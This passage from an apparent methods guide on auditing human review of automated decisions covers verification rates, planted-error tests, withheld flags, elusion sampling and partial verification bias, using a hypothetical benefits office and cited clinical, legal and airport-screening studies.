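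The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer, such as a verification rate of minus 8 per cent when Sp is 0.70 and q is 0.25. This happens either because chance has distorted a small sample or because the sample's error rates don't apply to the other cases. If Se and Sp add up to 1, the log is equally likely to classify checked and unchecked cases as checked, and the formula divides by zero. As the sum approaches 1, small errors in Se or Sp produce large errors in v. Fixing the log, for example by marking automatic openings, is therefore better than relying on a large correction.

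### Measurements from real use

Few published figures approximate a verification rate, and their denominators differ greatly. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults to see whether people open the sources behind AI search summaries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how users respond when the company's coding agent asks for permission to act. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines conversations with the company's chatbot for signs of fact-checking. The table lists them with the medical and insurance figures.

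| Source | Denominator | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 9,775 follow-up visits to eye clinics | Doctor opened no earlier eye-clinic visit note in 51.6% | Opening |
| Emén and colleagues | Test reviews by 29 doctors, three patients each | Average of 8.3 notes and 2.9 links opened per review | Opening |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google results with an AI summary (12,593 searches) | User clicked a link in the summary in 1% | Opening |
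| ProPublica | Over 300,000 denials in two months | Average of 1.2 seconds each | Speed and approval |
| Anthropic, coding agent | Permission prompts, number not given | Users approved 97% | Approval |
| Anthropic, chatbot | 9,830 conversations in one week | Fact-checking 3.7 points less common when the chatbot produced a document, code or similar | Checks mentioned in the chat |

The search figure is the closest to a verification rate, because a summary is an automated output and the pages it cites are source material. Pew Research Center inferred each click from the next address the person visited. It reran the searches in April 2025 to see which links the March summaries had cited, and collected at most three links from each. It would therefore have missed a click on a fourth link or a source that someone opened two steps later. Users also clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent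 of these visits, and some of those clicks may have been checks. Even so, most people seem to have read the summary and opened nothing. However, they were not reviewers deciding someone else's case, and for many searches a mistake would hardly matter.

The eye doctors weren't reviewing automated outputs, so the 51.6 per cent is not a failure rate, and Chen and colleagues say that their findings do not imply inadequate care. The choice of denominator also matters. Doctors opened an average of only 2.6 per cent of all available notes, but nobody needs a patient's entire history for a routine follow-up.

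The doctors in Emén and colleagues' study had summaries to check, mostly written by a physician, with links to the underlying notes. Following a link is at least a partial check of the summary. The doctors followed an average of 2.9 links, but calculating a checking rate would also require the number of statements they could have followed up. They also worked in undisturbed test sessions outside clinical hours.

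The chatbot figure depends on users saying in the conversation that they are checking something. Anthropic acknowledges that users may test code or show a draft to a colleague elsewhere, so sensitivity is probably low and may differ between kinds of task. Suppose that users check facts at the same rate, 20 per cent, in ordinary chats and in chats that produce a document or code. If 60 per cent of those checks appear in the ordinary chats but only 41.5 per cent appear in the others, the measured rates will be 12 and 8.3 per cent. That difference in sensitivity alone would produce the whole gap of 3.7 points.

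Anthropic interprets the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may well be true, but careful developers would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93 per cent. Neither figure covers commands that run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human approval, since it was announcing an automated check to replace most of the prompts.

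An access log couldn't show how often these users check commands, because each command is already visible in the prompt and users don't have to open anything to read it. Response times could show that some approvals came too quickly for anyone to have read the command. For slower approvals, Anthropic would need to use an eye tracker or insert a dangerous command, whose approval would show that the user had missed the danger.

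## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a case with a known wrong output, which an auditor places in the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Access logs can't replace this test, because the software was right in most of the cases they record. They may show how often a benefits reviewer opens the payslips, but they contain too few wrong flags to show how often she opens them when the flag is wrong, or whether she then notices the mistake.

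### Building the test

The planted errors should be ones the software really makes. Override records are the easiest place to find examples, but they include only errors that reviewers noticed, so a test built from them alone would be too easy. Appeals and independent re-examinations of approved cases supply some of the errors that reviewers missed. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people reviewed figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers planted four kinds of mistake that language models had made with similar reports in an earlier study.

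The auditor also needs to know which errors matter. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used software that drafts notes of patient visits. They evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. An auditor could plant errors that score high on such a scale.

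The review *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to identify, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. But some omissions are hardly errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafted notes that found six omissions. Six doctors had also written notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. Planting such an omission would penalise reviewers for agreeing with most of their colleagues, so the auditor should first ask experts whether the missing fact would change the decision.

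Next, the auditor has to build cases with errors that are visible only in the source material. For the benefits office, a good starting point is a real case that was wrongly flagged and that staff have already corrected. The auditor changes the name, employer and dates in both the claim and the payslips. The reviewer's screen then shows an ordinary score and the usual line about payroll income, and only the March payslip shows the back pay. A declared income of minus 400 euros would be a bad planted error, because the reviewer could reject the claim without opening anything.

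Two small trials will find most faults in the planted flags. In the first, colleagues see only the summaries of planted and genuine flags, without the payslips, and try to pick out the planted ones. If they can, reviewers probably can too. In the second, colleagues study the full payslips and try to find each error. If experienced people can't find an error with unlimited time, including it would lower the measured detection rate for reasons unrelated to the reviewers. The auditor should also decide in advance what counts as a catch. Dismissing a planted flag counts, but referring it to a colleague needs a separate category because the outcome depends on what the colleague does.

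### Running it in a live queue

The office should assign planted cases to reviewers and days at random, and tell as few people as possible which cases are planted. Their claim numbers and upload dates have to fit the cases around them. Two reviewers who sit together shouldn't receive the same planted case, since one might mention its strange payslip to the other.

Before a planted case enters the queue, the office needs a reliable way to prevent it from having real effects. A fictional claimant is safer than an altered record for a real one, because a failure in the test then can't stop anyone's rent payments. The auditor keeps a list of planted cases outside the reviewer's system, and the software that changes payments and sends letters blocks any action on a listed case. The office should run one planted case through the whole process as a rehearsal. If the reviewer might call the employer,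 the phone number on the payslip has to reach a member of the audit team. The office should also remove planted cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the software. When the test is of someone reviewing a coding agent, a planted dangerous command should run only in an isolated copy of the project, if it runs at all.

For each case with a planted error, the auditor records which pages the reviewer opened before her first decision and what she decided. At the end of the round, the auditor tells reviewers which cases had planted errors and asks whether they had suspected any of them before deciding. Feedback after every planted error would help reviewers learn, but it would also alert them to watch for the next one. If the auditor also asks reviewers about a case two minutes after they decide it, such as what the March payslip showed, he should do the same for some ordinary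 cases so that the questions don't reveal which cases were planted.

### What the result identifies

Suppose the office plants 100 errors. In this hypothetical round, "opened" means that the reviewer opened every page the case needed before deciding.

| | Caught | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source opened | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Source not opened | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The catch rate is 35 per cent. The verification rate, v, is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.40. The detection rate, d, is 32 ÷ 40, or 0.80, and the unaided catch rate, u, is 3 ÷ 60, or 0.05. The three rates reproduce the catch rate:

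vd + (1 − v)u = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.35

Without the access records, the auditor would know only the catch rate of 35 per cent. An office whose reviewers opened the source every time but recognised only 35 of the 100 errors would have the same rate, and telling them to check more would achieve nothing. In the office in the table, raising v to 0.90 would bring the catch rate to 72.5 per cent if d and u stayed the same, whereas perfect recognition after checking would bring it only to 43 per cent.

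That forecast assumes reviewers would do as well on the cases they now skip. They may not, because the 40 checks could have come mainly from the most careful reviewers, or from cases with the clearest documents. The auditor could test this by displaying the payslips automatically for a random half of the planted errors. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors they chose to check but only 50 per cent of those with payslips displayed automatically, showing them more payslips would help less than forecast.

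The result also gives the verification rate among wrong outputs. In the earlier hypothetical set with 200 errors, an auditor who had only the overall rate could tell only that reviewers missed between 40 and 190 of them. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, a 35 per cent catch rate means reviewers missed about 130, with a margin of error that depends on how many errors the auditor planted.

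A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every planted error, so the auditor also needs to know how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs. The test cannot measure how often the software is wrong, because the auditor decided how many errors to plant.

### When a plant looks odd

If a planted flag looks strange, the reviewer is more likely to open the payslips, and the measured verification rate will be too high. The auditor can detect this by comparing how often the same reviewers open the payslips for planted flags and for ordinary flags of the same type and score. This requires only the access records, so the auditor doesn't have to know which ordinary flags were right.

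Suppose reviewers open the payslips for 70 of 100 planted errors but for only 40 per cent of matching ordinary flags. The planted errors may look artificial, or reviewers may be good at sensing that a flag is wrong. An independent re-examination of ordinary cases can help show which explanation is right. If it finds 30 wrong flags and reviewers had opened the payslips for 13 of them (43 per cent), the planted errors probably look artificial. If reviewers had opened the payslips for 21 of them (70 per cent), they were responding to something that real errors share with the planted ones.

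With d at 0.80 and u at 0.05, lowering the verification rate from 70 to 43 per cent reduces the catch rate from 57.5 to about 37 per cent. Even the lower catch rate could be too high, since a strange planted error may also be easier to recognise once the reviewer opens the payslips.

Opening rates can be equal even if the plants are unrealistic. If a reviewer can tell from the summary that a flag is a test, she may dismiss it without opening anything. That raises u and either lowers v or leaves it unchanged. An unaided catch rate well above the rate for genuine errors is therefore another reason to inspect the plants.

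### Mystery shoppers, projected guns and mock evidence

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests that organisations using AI consider a form of planted error. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives out deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This probably means that the organisation supplies misleading information in cases where a careful reviewer ought to disagree. Read literally, however, it means that the reviewer receives the misleading information only after disagreeing, which would test whether someone could talk her out of a decision.

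Binns and Gallo's 2019 blog post for the ICO, *Automated Decision Making*, supports that reading. It summarises existing guidance as requiring reviewers to consider all the available input data and not to apply recommendations routinely. A planted error can test for both if the organisation also logs what the reviewer opened. The ICO adds that the exercise "ensures" that the reviewer's input is meaningful, which is too strong, because a test can find that review is failing without fixing it.

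Airports run a much larger programme of planted cases. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's belongings and records whether the security screener detects it. This also gives screeners frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before returning to screening.

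Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport. They then asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the projected images. After correcting for deliberately oversampling misses, they calculated that 34 per cent of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an unlikely angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Only 8 per cent of images with a threat in a bag or suitcase looked unrealistic, compared with 65 per cent of those with a threat among loose items in a tray.

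Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. In a rough calculation that assumes screeners caught every unrealistic image, those images account for 34 of the 88 hits in every 100 projections. The other 54 hits come from 66 realistic images, which lowers the hit rate from 88 to 82 per cent. The drop could be larger if some realistic-looking images contained cues that screeners respond to but cannot name. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test.

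In threat image projection, the X-ray image is on the screener's display for every bag. The hit rate is therefore closer to a detection rate for people who always have the source in front of them, and it doesn't measure the verification rate. A benefits office couldn't expect to match that hit rate while its reviewers need a separate login to see a payslip.

Forensic laboratories use a similar method called blind proficiency testing. Quality staff prepare mock evidence with a known answer, such as a powder whose composition they know, and arrange for it to arrive as an ordinary police case. In a declared proficiency test, the analyst knows it is a test and may take more care than usual. The blind version also tests how the laboratory receives the evidence and reports the result. It takes more work to prepare because the packaging, paperwork and story behind the request must all be convincing.

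An analyst can't identify a powder without examining it, so this kind of test also measures detection more than checking. A closer parallel to the benefits office would be a fingerprint examiner who receives a wrong match from a database. The laboratory could record whether she compared the prints herself before accepting it.

### Three trials with known errors

*Bias in the Loop*, a version of which later appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports an experiment by Beck and colleagues with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online work platform. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value labelled as an AI system's, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had written all the values. The first three were either all right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. The results come from the other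 seven, four of which were wrong.

How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They rejected 82 per cent of values with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of values from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They rejected only 31 per cent when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts. An auditor could therefore report a catch rate of 82 or 31 per cent for the same people by planting different errors, and should publish the rate for each type.

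The table was always on the same screen as the AI's value, and nothing recorded whether participants looked at it, so the experiment can't separate v from d. Failure to look is unlikely to explain the 31 per cent, though, since the same people caught most of the errors that needed only a comparison with the table. Review time would not have exposed the problem either. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on right ones, and their average time was also the same whether they answered correctly or not.

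Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong values than the others, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, against 66 for the others). Counting only the errors participants caught would have made the extra step look purely harmful. For one company's table, the AI's value was technically correct, but only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

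The participants were paid crowdworkers with no stake in the emissions figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks resembling their own work. It suggests that participants in many other studies had little incentive to review the recommendations properly. This caution is reasonable, but practising doctors in the next trial also did badly on a familiar task.

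Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician addressed all four.

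At least 65 per cent of the physicians missed each error, but only 35 to 45 per cent sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that counts edits as evidence of checking would credit all of these physicians with having checked the draft. In a survey after the task, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

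This trial was small, and physicians may take less care in a simulation than when replying to a real patient. But more than one in five drafts contained an error, and if physicians pay less attention when errors are rarer, they would miss a larger share of them in ordinary use. The published accounts of the trial do not report separate catch rates for physicians who reread the patient's message and those who read only the draft. For the child with ketoacidosis, separate rates would show whether physicians had overlooked the symptoms or had not understood what they meant.

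*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results of the third trial, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI aid for classifying heart sounds and lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

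Anyone who followed the aid throughout the last block would have got every case wrong, so the physicians must have rejected many of its answers. Yet only six of the 48 volunteered that the aid had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. People can evidently reject many wrong outputs without concluding that a system has deteriorated, so a manager who relies on reviewers' reports may be slow to learn of a decline.

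As Neely acknowledges, this was a laboratory task on one diagnostic skill, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Auditors shouldn't assume that the 58 per cent figure applies to a working clinic. But an audit could use the trial's design by increasing the number of planted errors of one type over several weeks and recording when someone reports a pattern.

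### Withholding or delaying the recommendation

Planted errors show how reviewers respond when the software is wrong, but not what they would have decided without it. Beck and colleagues regret that their experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. An office can make this comparison by randomly withholding the recommendation in some cases. In those cases, the reviewer sees the claim and can open the payslips but decides without a score or flag.

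In a hypothetical trial, the office takes 400 flagged claims and hides the flags on a random half. Experts later find that 40 flags in each half were wrong.

| | Flag shown | Flag withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in which the reviewer opened the payslips | 72 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Payments suspended where the flag was right | 152 of 160 | 128 of 160 |
| Payments suspended where the flag was wrong | 27 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

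Reviewers were randomly assigned to see the flag or not, so the differences between the groups are a fair estimate of its effect. The flag led to 24 more correct suspensions and 21 more wrong ones. Total mistakes hardly changed, at 35 with the flag and 38 without it, so comparing only overall accuracy would hide that the flag shifted harm to claimants who had done nothing wrong.

The first row measures how far the flag replaces the reviewer's own search, which is half of the definition of automation bias. Reviewers opened the payslips in 95 per cent of claims without a flag and 36 per cent of claims with one. Some of that difference may come from reviewers sensibly saving time, but the trial can't show how much. The 95 per cent figure isn't the office's verification rate, because the flag is always present in ordinary work.

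If every claim that reaches a reviewer has a flag, she can also guess that a claim without a visible flag had one. Mixing in claims that the software never flagged would remove that hint. The office should reveal the withheld flag before the case closes and ask a colleague to resolve any disagreement, so that it doesn't lose correct warnings. This test differs from deleting a correct flag to see whether the reviewer relies on its absence, because she knows throughout that the recommendation is missing.

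*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who received erroneous recommendations from a language model with physicians who received error-free ones. This design lets researchers estimate how much harm wrong advice does compared with right advice, but they would still need a group with no advice to find out whether the software helps overall.

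An auditor can also measure how often the software's output changes a reviewer's answer by delaying that output. The reviewer studies the source material, such as payslips, and records a provisional answer, then sees the output and makes a final decision. Suppose the output is wrong in 100 cases. Her provisional answer is right in 80 of them, but she abandons 15 of those right answers after seeing the output. She read the evidence well enough in all 15 cases, so training her to read payslips would not prevent these errors. The auditor should also count how often a correct output leads her to fix her own mistake.

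The procedure requires the reviewer to study the source first, so it can't be used to estimate how often she would normally do so. It may also change her decision, for example if she feels committed to an answer once she has recorded it.

Many people recommend that reviewers form a view before seeing the software's answer, a remedy for automation bias known as "cognitive forcing". Neely reports that it did not improve performance in the heart-sound trial. In the final block, where the aid was always wrong, physicians who had formed a view first were right in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the aid's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so the gap may be partly chance, and an aid that is always wrong is an unusual test. But the result is a good reason to try the procedure before imposing it on every reviewer. Independent answers remain useful for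 estimating the software's error rate.

An office can also delay the flag by a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, without asking for a provisional answer. If it delays the flag in randomly chosen cases, it can compare them with the rest to see whether reviewers use the delay to open the payslips or just wait for the flag.

### Deception, harm and changed expectations

Reviewers may reasonably object to a test that deceives them. The office can reduce the deception by announcing that some future cases will be tests, without saying which, and by explaining what it will do with the results. The announcement will probably make people more careful for a while. The auditor can measure this change by comparing access records from before and after the announcement. If reviewers opened the payslips for 36 per cent of ordinary flags in the month before the announcement and 50 per cent during the test,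 the auditor could take d and u from the plants and use 36 per cent for v. With d at 0.80 and u at 0.05, the estimated catch rate would be 32 per cent instead of 42.5 per cent.

The office should also promise not to discipline anyone on the basis of results from a few planted errors. If ten equally good reviewers each receive ten planted errors and have a 35 per cent chance of catching each one, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one reviewer will catch no more than one. A manager who didn't expect this would blame that reviewer for bad luck. In an overloaded office, a low catch rate may also reflect the workload.

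A more serious objection to testing in a live queue is that it could cause harm. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues that early testing of AI tools for patient messages needs a secure, isolated environment, because direct integration with live health records can put patients' data at risk. That seems right for a new system or an untested safeguard. But reviewers in an isolated environment know they are being tested, so it is a poor place to measure how often they check when nobody seems to be watching. It is better for measuring d, because the auditor can ask everyone to open the source. An office could start there and add a few planted errors to the live queue only after showing that it can keep them from causing harm.

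Even when a planted error harms nobody, checking it takes time away from real claims. In the round of 100 planted errors, the 40 checks would take about four hours at six minutes each. Planting errors is hard to justify if that delay leaves urgent claims waiting, but the office could schedule extra staff time for the test.

Planted errors can also make errors seem more common, which can change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. If a reviewer normally receives a wrong flag about every eleven working days, planting one a day makes wrong flags about twelve times as common. People searching X-ray images miss more threats when threats are rare, and airports add fake ones to the images partly for that reason. Airports want the extra alertness, but it is a source of error for an auditor measuring how reviewers normally behave.

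The evidence on how easily planted errors make reviewers more careful is mixed. The Berlin students who had seen an automated aid fail once were more careful for the rest of the session. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong values at the start made no difference to how participants handled the next seven. A reviewer who misses a planted error also has no reason to think errors have become more common until someone tells her. Planting few errors over a long period and saving the feedback for the end should limit the effect. The auditor can look for the effect by tracking ordinary cases. If reviewers open more payslips each week as the test continues, the later results will overstate normal checking. An office may keep the programme running because it makes reviewers more careful, but the measured catch rate will then apply only while the programme continues.

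Reviewers will recognise some plants however carefully the auditor makes them. Reviewers who open the payslips have more chances to notice that something is artificial, so discarding every plant that a reviewer says she recognised would remove too many checks and make v look too low. Some reviewers will also say afterwards that they recognised a plant when they had not. The auditor should report the results with and without the recognised plants, then replace any plant that several people identified for the same reason.

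## Auditing cases the system did not flag

Planted errors and withheld flags test what reviewers do with the cases that reach them. In the hypothetical benefits office, 1,410 of the 1,500 daily claims never reach anyone, including the one from the man whose employer misspelled his surname. For unflagged claims like his, an auditor can ask how often the absence of a flag is wrong (the error rate, e) and how often a person checks the claim before relying on that absence (the verification rate, v).

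An audit can measure how often the software misses errors without showing whether caseworkers check its output. Suppose two offices use the same software, and unflagged claims are paid only after a caseworker releases them. The caseworker can open the claimant's file first. In each office, the software leaves 50,000 claims unflagged in a quarter, and 200 of them come from people with undeclared income. Caseworkers in the first office release claims in batches without opening any files, so they release all 200. Those in the second office check half the claims and recognise 80 per cent of the missed cases they check, so they release 120. An auditor who samples the claims before the caseworkers see them will find about 0.4 per cent wrong in both offices. An auditor who samples only released claims will find a lower error rate in the second office, about 0.24 per cent, but won't know whether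 the software missed fewer cases there or the caseworkers caught more.

### Sampling unflagged cases at random

American lawyers have a routine method for answering the first question, called an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents that the other requests, often from among hundreds of thousands of emails, so it searches for them with search terms or trained software. The documents that the search leaves behind, along with any that reviewers read and judged irrelevant, form the null set. For the test, someone reads a random sample of the null set and counts the relevant documents in it. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The corresponding share for unflagged cases is e.

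Parties don't always want the test. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the plaintiffs proposed a random sample of the null set, but the defendants wanted to discuss further searches only if the other side reasonably believed that certain documents were missing. The defendants' approach has the same weakness as waiting for incident reports, because people seldom have a reason to suspect that a document they have never seen exists.

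Suppose an auditor draws 1,500 of the 50,000 unflagged claims at random, and experts find six with undeclared income. The error rate is 6 ÷ 1,500, or 0.4 per cent, so the estimate is about 200 missed cases among the 50,000. Six is a small count, and another sample could easily have contained three or ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 435 missed cases. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true figure in at least 95 per cent of samples.

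To judge whether 200 missed cases is a lot, the auditor needs to know how many the software found. Suppose it flagged 750 claims in the same quarter and experts confirmed that 600 of those flags were right. The system's sensitivity, which lawyers call recall, is the share of cases needing action that it flagged, in this example 600 ÷ 800, or 75 per cent. Sensitivity could be as low as 58 per cent if the software missed 435 cases, or as high as 89 per cent if it missed 73. The office could therefore report correctly that 99.6 per cent of its unflagged claims were right, even though the software missed a quarter of the cases it should have flagged.

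The experts need to check sources the software did not use, such as tax records. An expert who only repeats the software's search by surname will also miss the man with the undeclared job.

The benefits auditor also shouldn't know which claims the software left unflagged, or she will expect to find nothing wrong with them. A 2018 order from the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* required each side that used software to draw 500 documents that its review had found relevant, 500 that a person had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. A lawyer who knew the case then read all 3,000 mixed together, without being told which group each document came from or how it had been judged. The auditor's sample could similarly mix claims whose flags reviewers acted on, claims whose flags they dismissed, and unflagged claims,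 with the scores removed.

Including the first two groups also corrects the count of cases the software found. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from a trade body for legal document specialists, warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall. In the example, an office whose reviewers approved all 750 flags without checking them might count all 750 as right. It would then report a sensitivity of 750 ÷ 950, or 79 per cent, because automation bias had led it to count 150 wrong flags as correct.

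### What a low error rate can hide

In the patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a company read 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08 per cent. By the time of a 2023 order in the case, the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, and the special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to resolve such disputes, estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95 per cent interval for that estimate is wide, from roughly 70 to 2,000.

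The other side then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more documents, all of them relevant. The special master doubted the test partly because none of these had been in the sample. That is a weak reason, because a random sample of that size had only about an 11 per cent chance of including any of 28 particular documents, and finding 28 is compatible with an estimate of several hundred missed documents. He also objected, with better reason, that the company had collected two people's entire mailboxes instead of only the four years at issue. This filled the null set with irrelevant emails and lowered the elusion rate without reducing the number of missed documents. If a benefits office added 50,000 claims from pensioners with no earnings to its unflagged group, its error rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent, but it would still have missed the same 200 cases.

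The special master also ordered the company to review the results of a second search term. An auditor can likewise run a targeted search after drawing the random sample, for instance for claimants whose names closely resemble a name in the payroll file. This may find many missed cases, but the auditor can't include them in the error rate, because he looked where he expected to find them.

The company's sample size probably came from a convention. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, which led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" among lawyers. Two percentage points of 50,000 claims is 1,000 claims, more than the software flagged. That margin is the worst case, and the interval is much narrower when errors are rare. But *The eDiscovery Medicine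 Show* (2021) objects that describing a sample by its margin of error implies that the same margin applies to recall (sensitivity). In the benefits example, the interval for the error rate is about 0.7 percentage points wide, while the interval for sensitivity is 31 points wide.

Repeating the test until the system passes also makes it look better than it is. Suppose the office will accept the software if a sample of 1,500 contains at most two missed cases. If the true error rate is 0.4 per cent, a single sample has a 6 per cent chance of passing, but an office that draws up to ten samples has a 47 per cent chance of getting a pass. Lewis and colleagues analyse a related mistake, in which lawyers re-estimate recall from the same sample as their review proceeds and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. In their simplest example, the target is 50 per cent and the sample contains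 ten relevant documents, and true recall averages about 45 per cent when the lawyers stop. The auditor should fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance. If he samples the same version of the software again, he should report the combined result.

### When the sample contains no missed cases

If the experts find nothing wrong in 1,500 unflagged claims, the best single estimate from the sample is zero, but missed cases may still exist. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no missed case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately:

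upper 95 per cent limit = 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. For 1,500 clean claims, the limit is 0.2 per cent, or 100 missed cases in 50,000. With 600 correct flags, the software's sensitivity would be at least 86 per cent. If the experts had read only 100 claims and found them all clean, the limit would be 3 per cent, or 1,500 missed cases, and sensitivity could be as low as 29 per cent.

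The limit is an unfavourable case that the sample hasn't ruled out, so it makes a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. They recommend combining the sample with prior knowledge. Suppose the previous quarter's sample of 1,500 contained one missed case and nothing has changed since. Together, the two samples contain one miss in 3,000, which suggests about 17 missed cases among 50,000 claims. At 500 euros each, the office would expect to lose about 8,500 euros, whereas it would set aside 50,000 if it based its budget on the limit.

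### When people check only the flags

Many organisations do not randomly sample unflagged cases. Their staff check flagged cases and learn about missed ones only by accident. If the office's experts examined only the 750 flagged cases, every case of undeclared income they found would be one the software had flagged, so the software's measured sensitivity would be 600 out of 600, or 100 per cent.

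Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when the people who receive a definitive test are mostly those who tested positive on the test under study. Doctors sometimes can't avoid it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for cancer that has spread, where a surgeon can take tissue from a bright spot but has nowhere to take it from if the scan is clear. A benefits office can avoid the bias more easily because it can open any claimant's file.

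The standard correction, from the statisticians Begg and Greenes, uses the checked cases in each group to estimate what the unchecked ones would have contained. In the hypothetical table, the experts had time to check only 500 of the 750 flags.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 750 | 50,000 |
| Claims the experts checked | 500 | 1,500 |
| Checked claims that needed action | 400 | 6 |
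| Share of checked claims that needed action | 80% | 0.4% |
| Estimated number needing action in the whole group | 600 | 200 |

Someone who used only the checked claims would calculate a sensitivity of 400 ÷ 406, or 99 per cent. The correction first multiplies each group's size by its share needing action:

sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged claims, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of checked claims in each group that needed action. The result is 600 ÷ 800, or 75 per cent. An equivalent method weights each checked claim by the number of claims it represents, so each checked flagged claim counts as 1.5 claims and each checked unflagged claim as about 33.

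Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that a few diagnoses can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. In their hypothetical example, 500 patients have a scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find disease in 5. The sensitivity is 91 per cent before correction and 57 per cent after it. If the doctors had found disease in only two of those 40 patients, the corrected figure would be 77 per cent. It would be 87 per cent with one and 100 per cent with none.

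Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent because it had no false negatives, and a single one would have lowered the figure to about 70 per cent. A heart study with 32 false negatives had a much more stable estimate of 65 per cent, which would have changed by only about three points if there had been 25 or 40 false negatives. The stability of the estimate therefore depends more on the number of missed cases in the sample than on the number of cases checked. When the sample contains no missed cases, the auditor should use the rule of three instead of reporting a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent.

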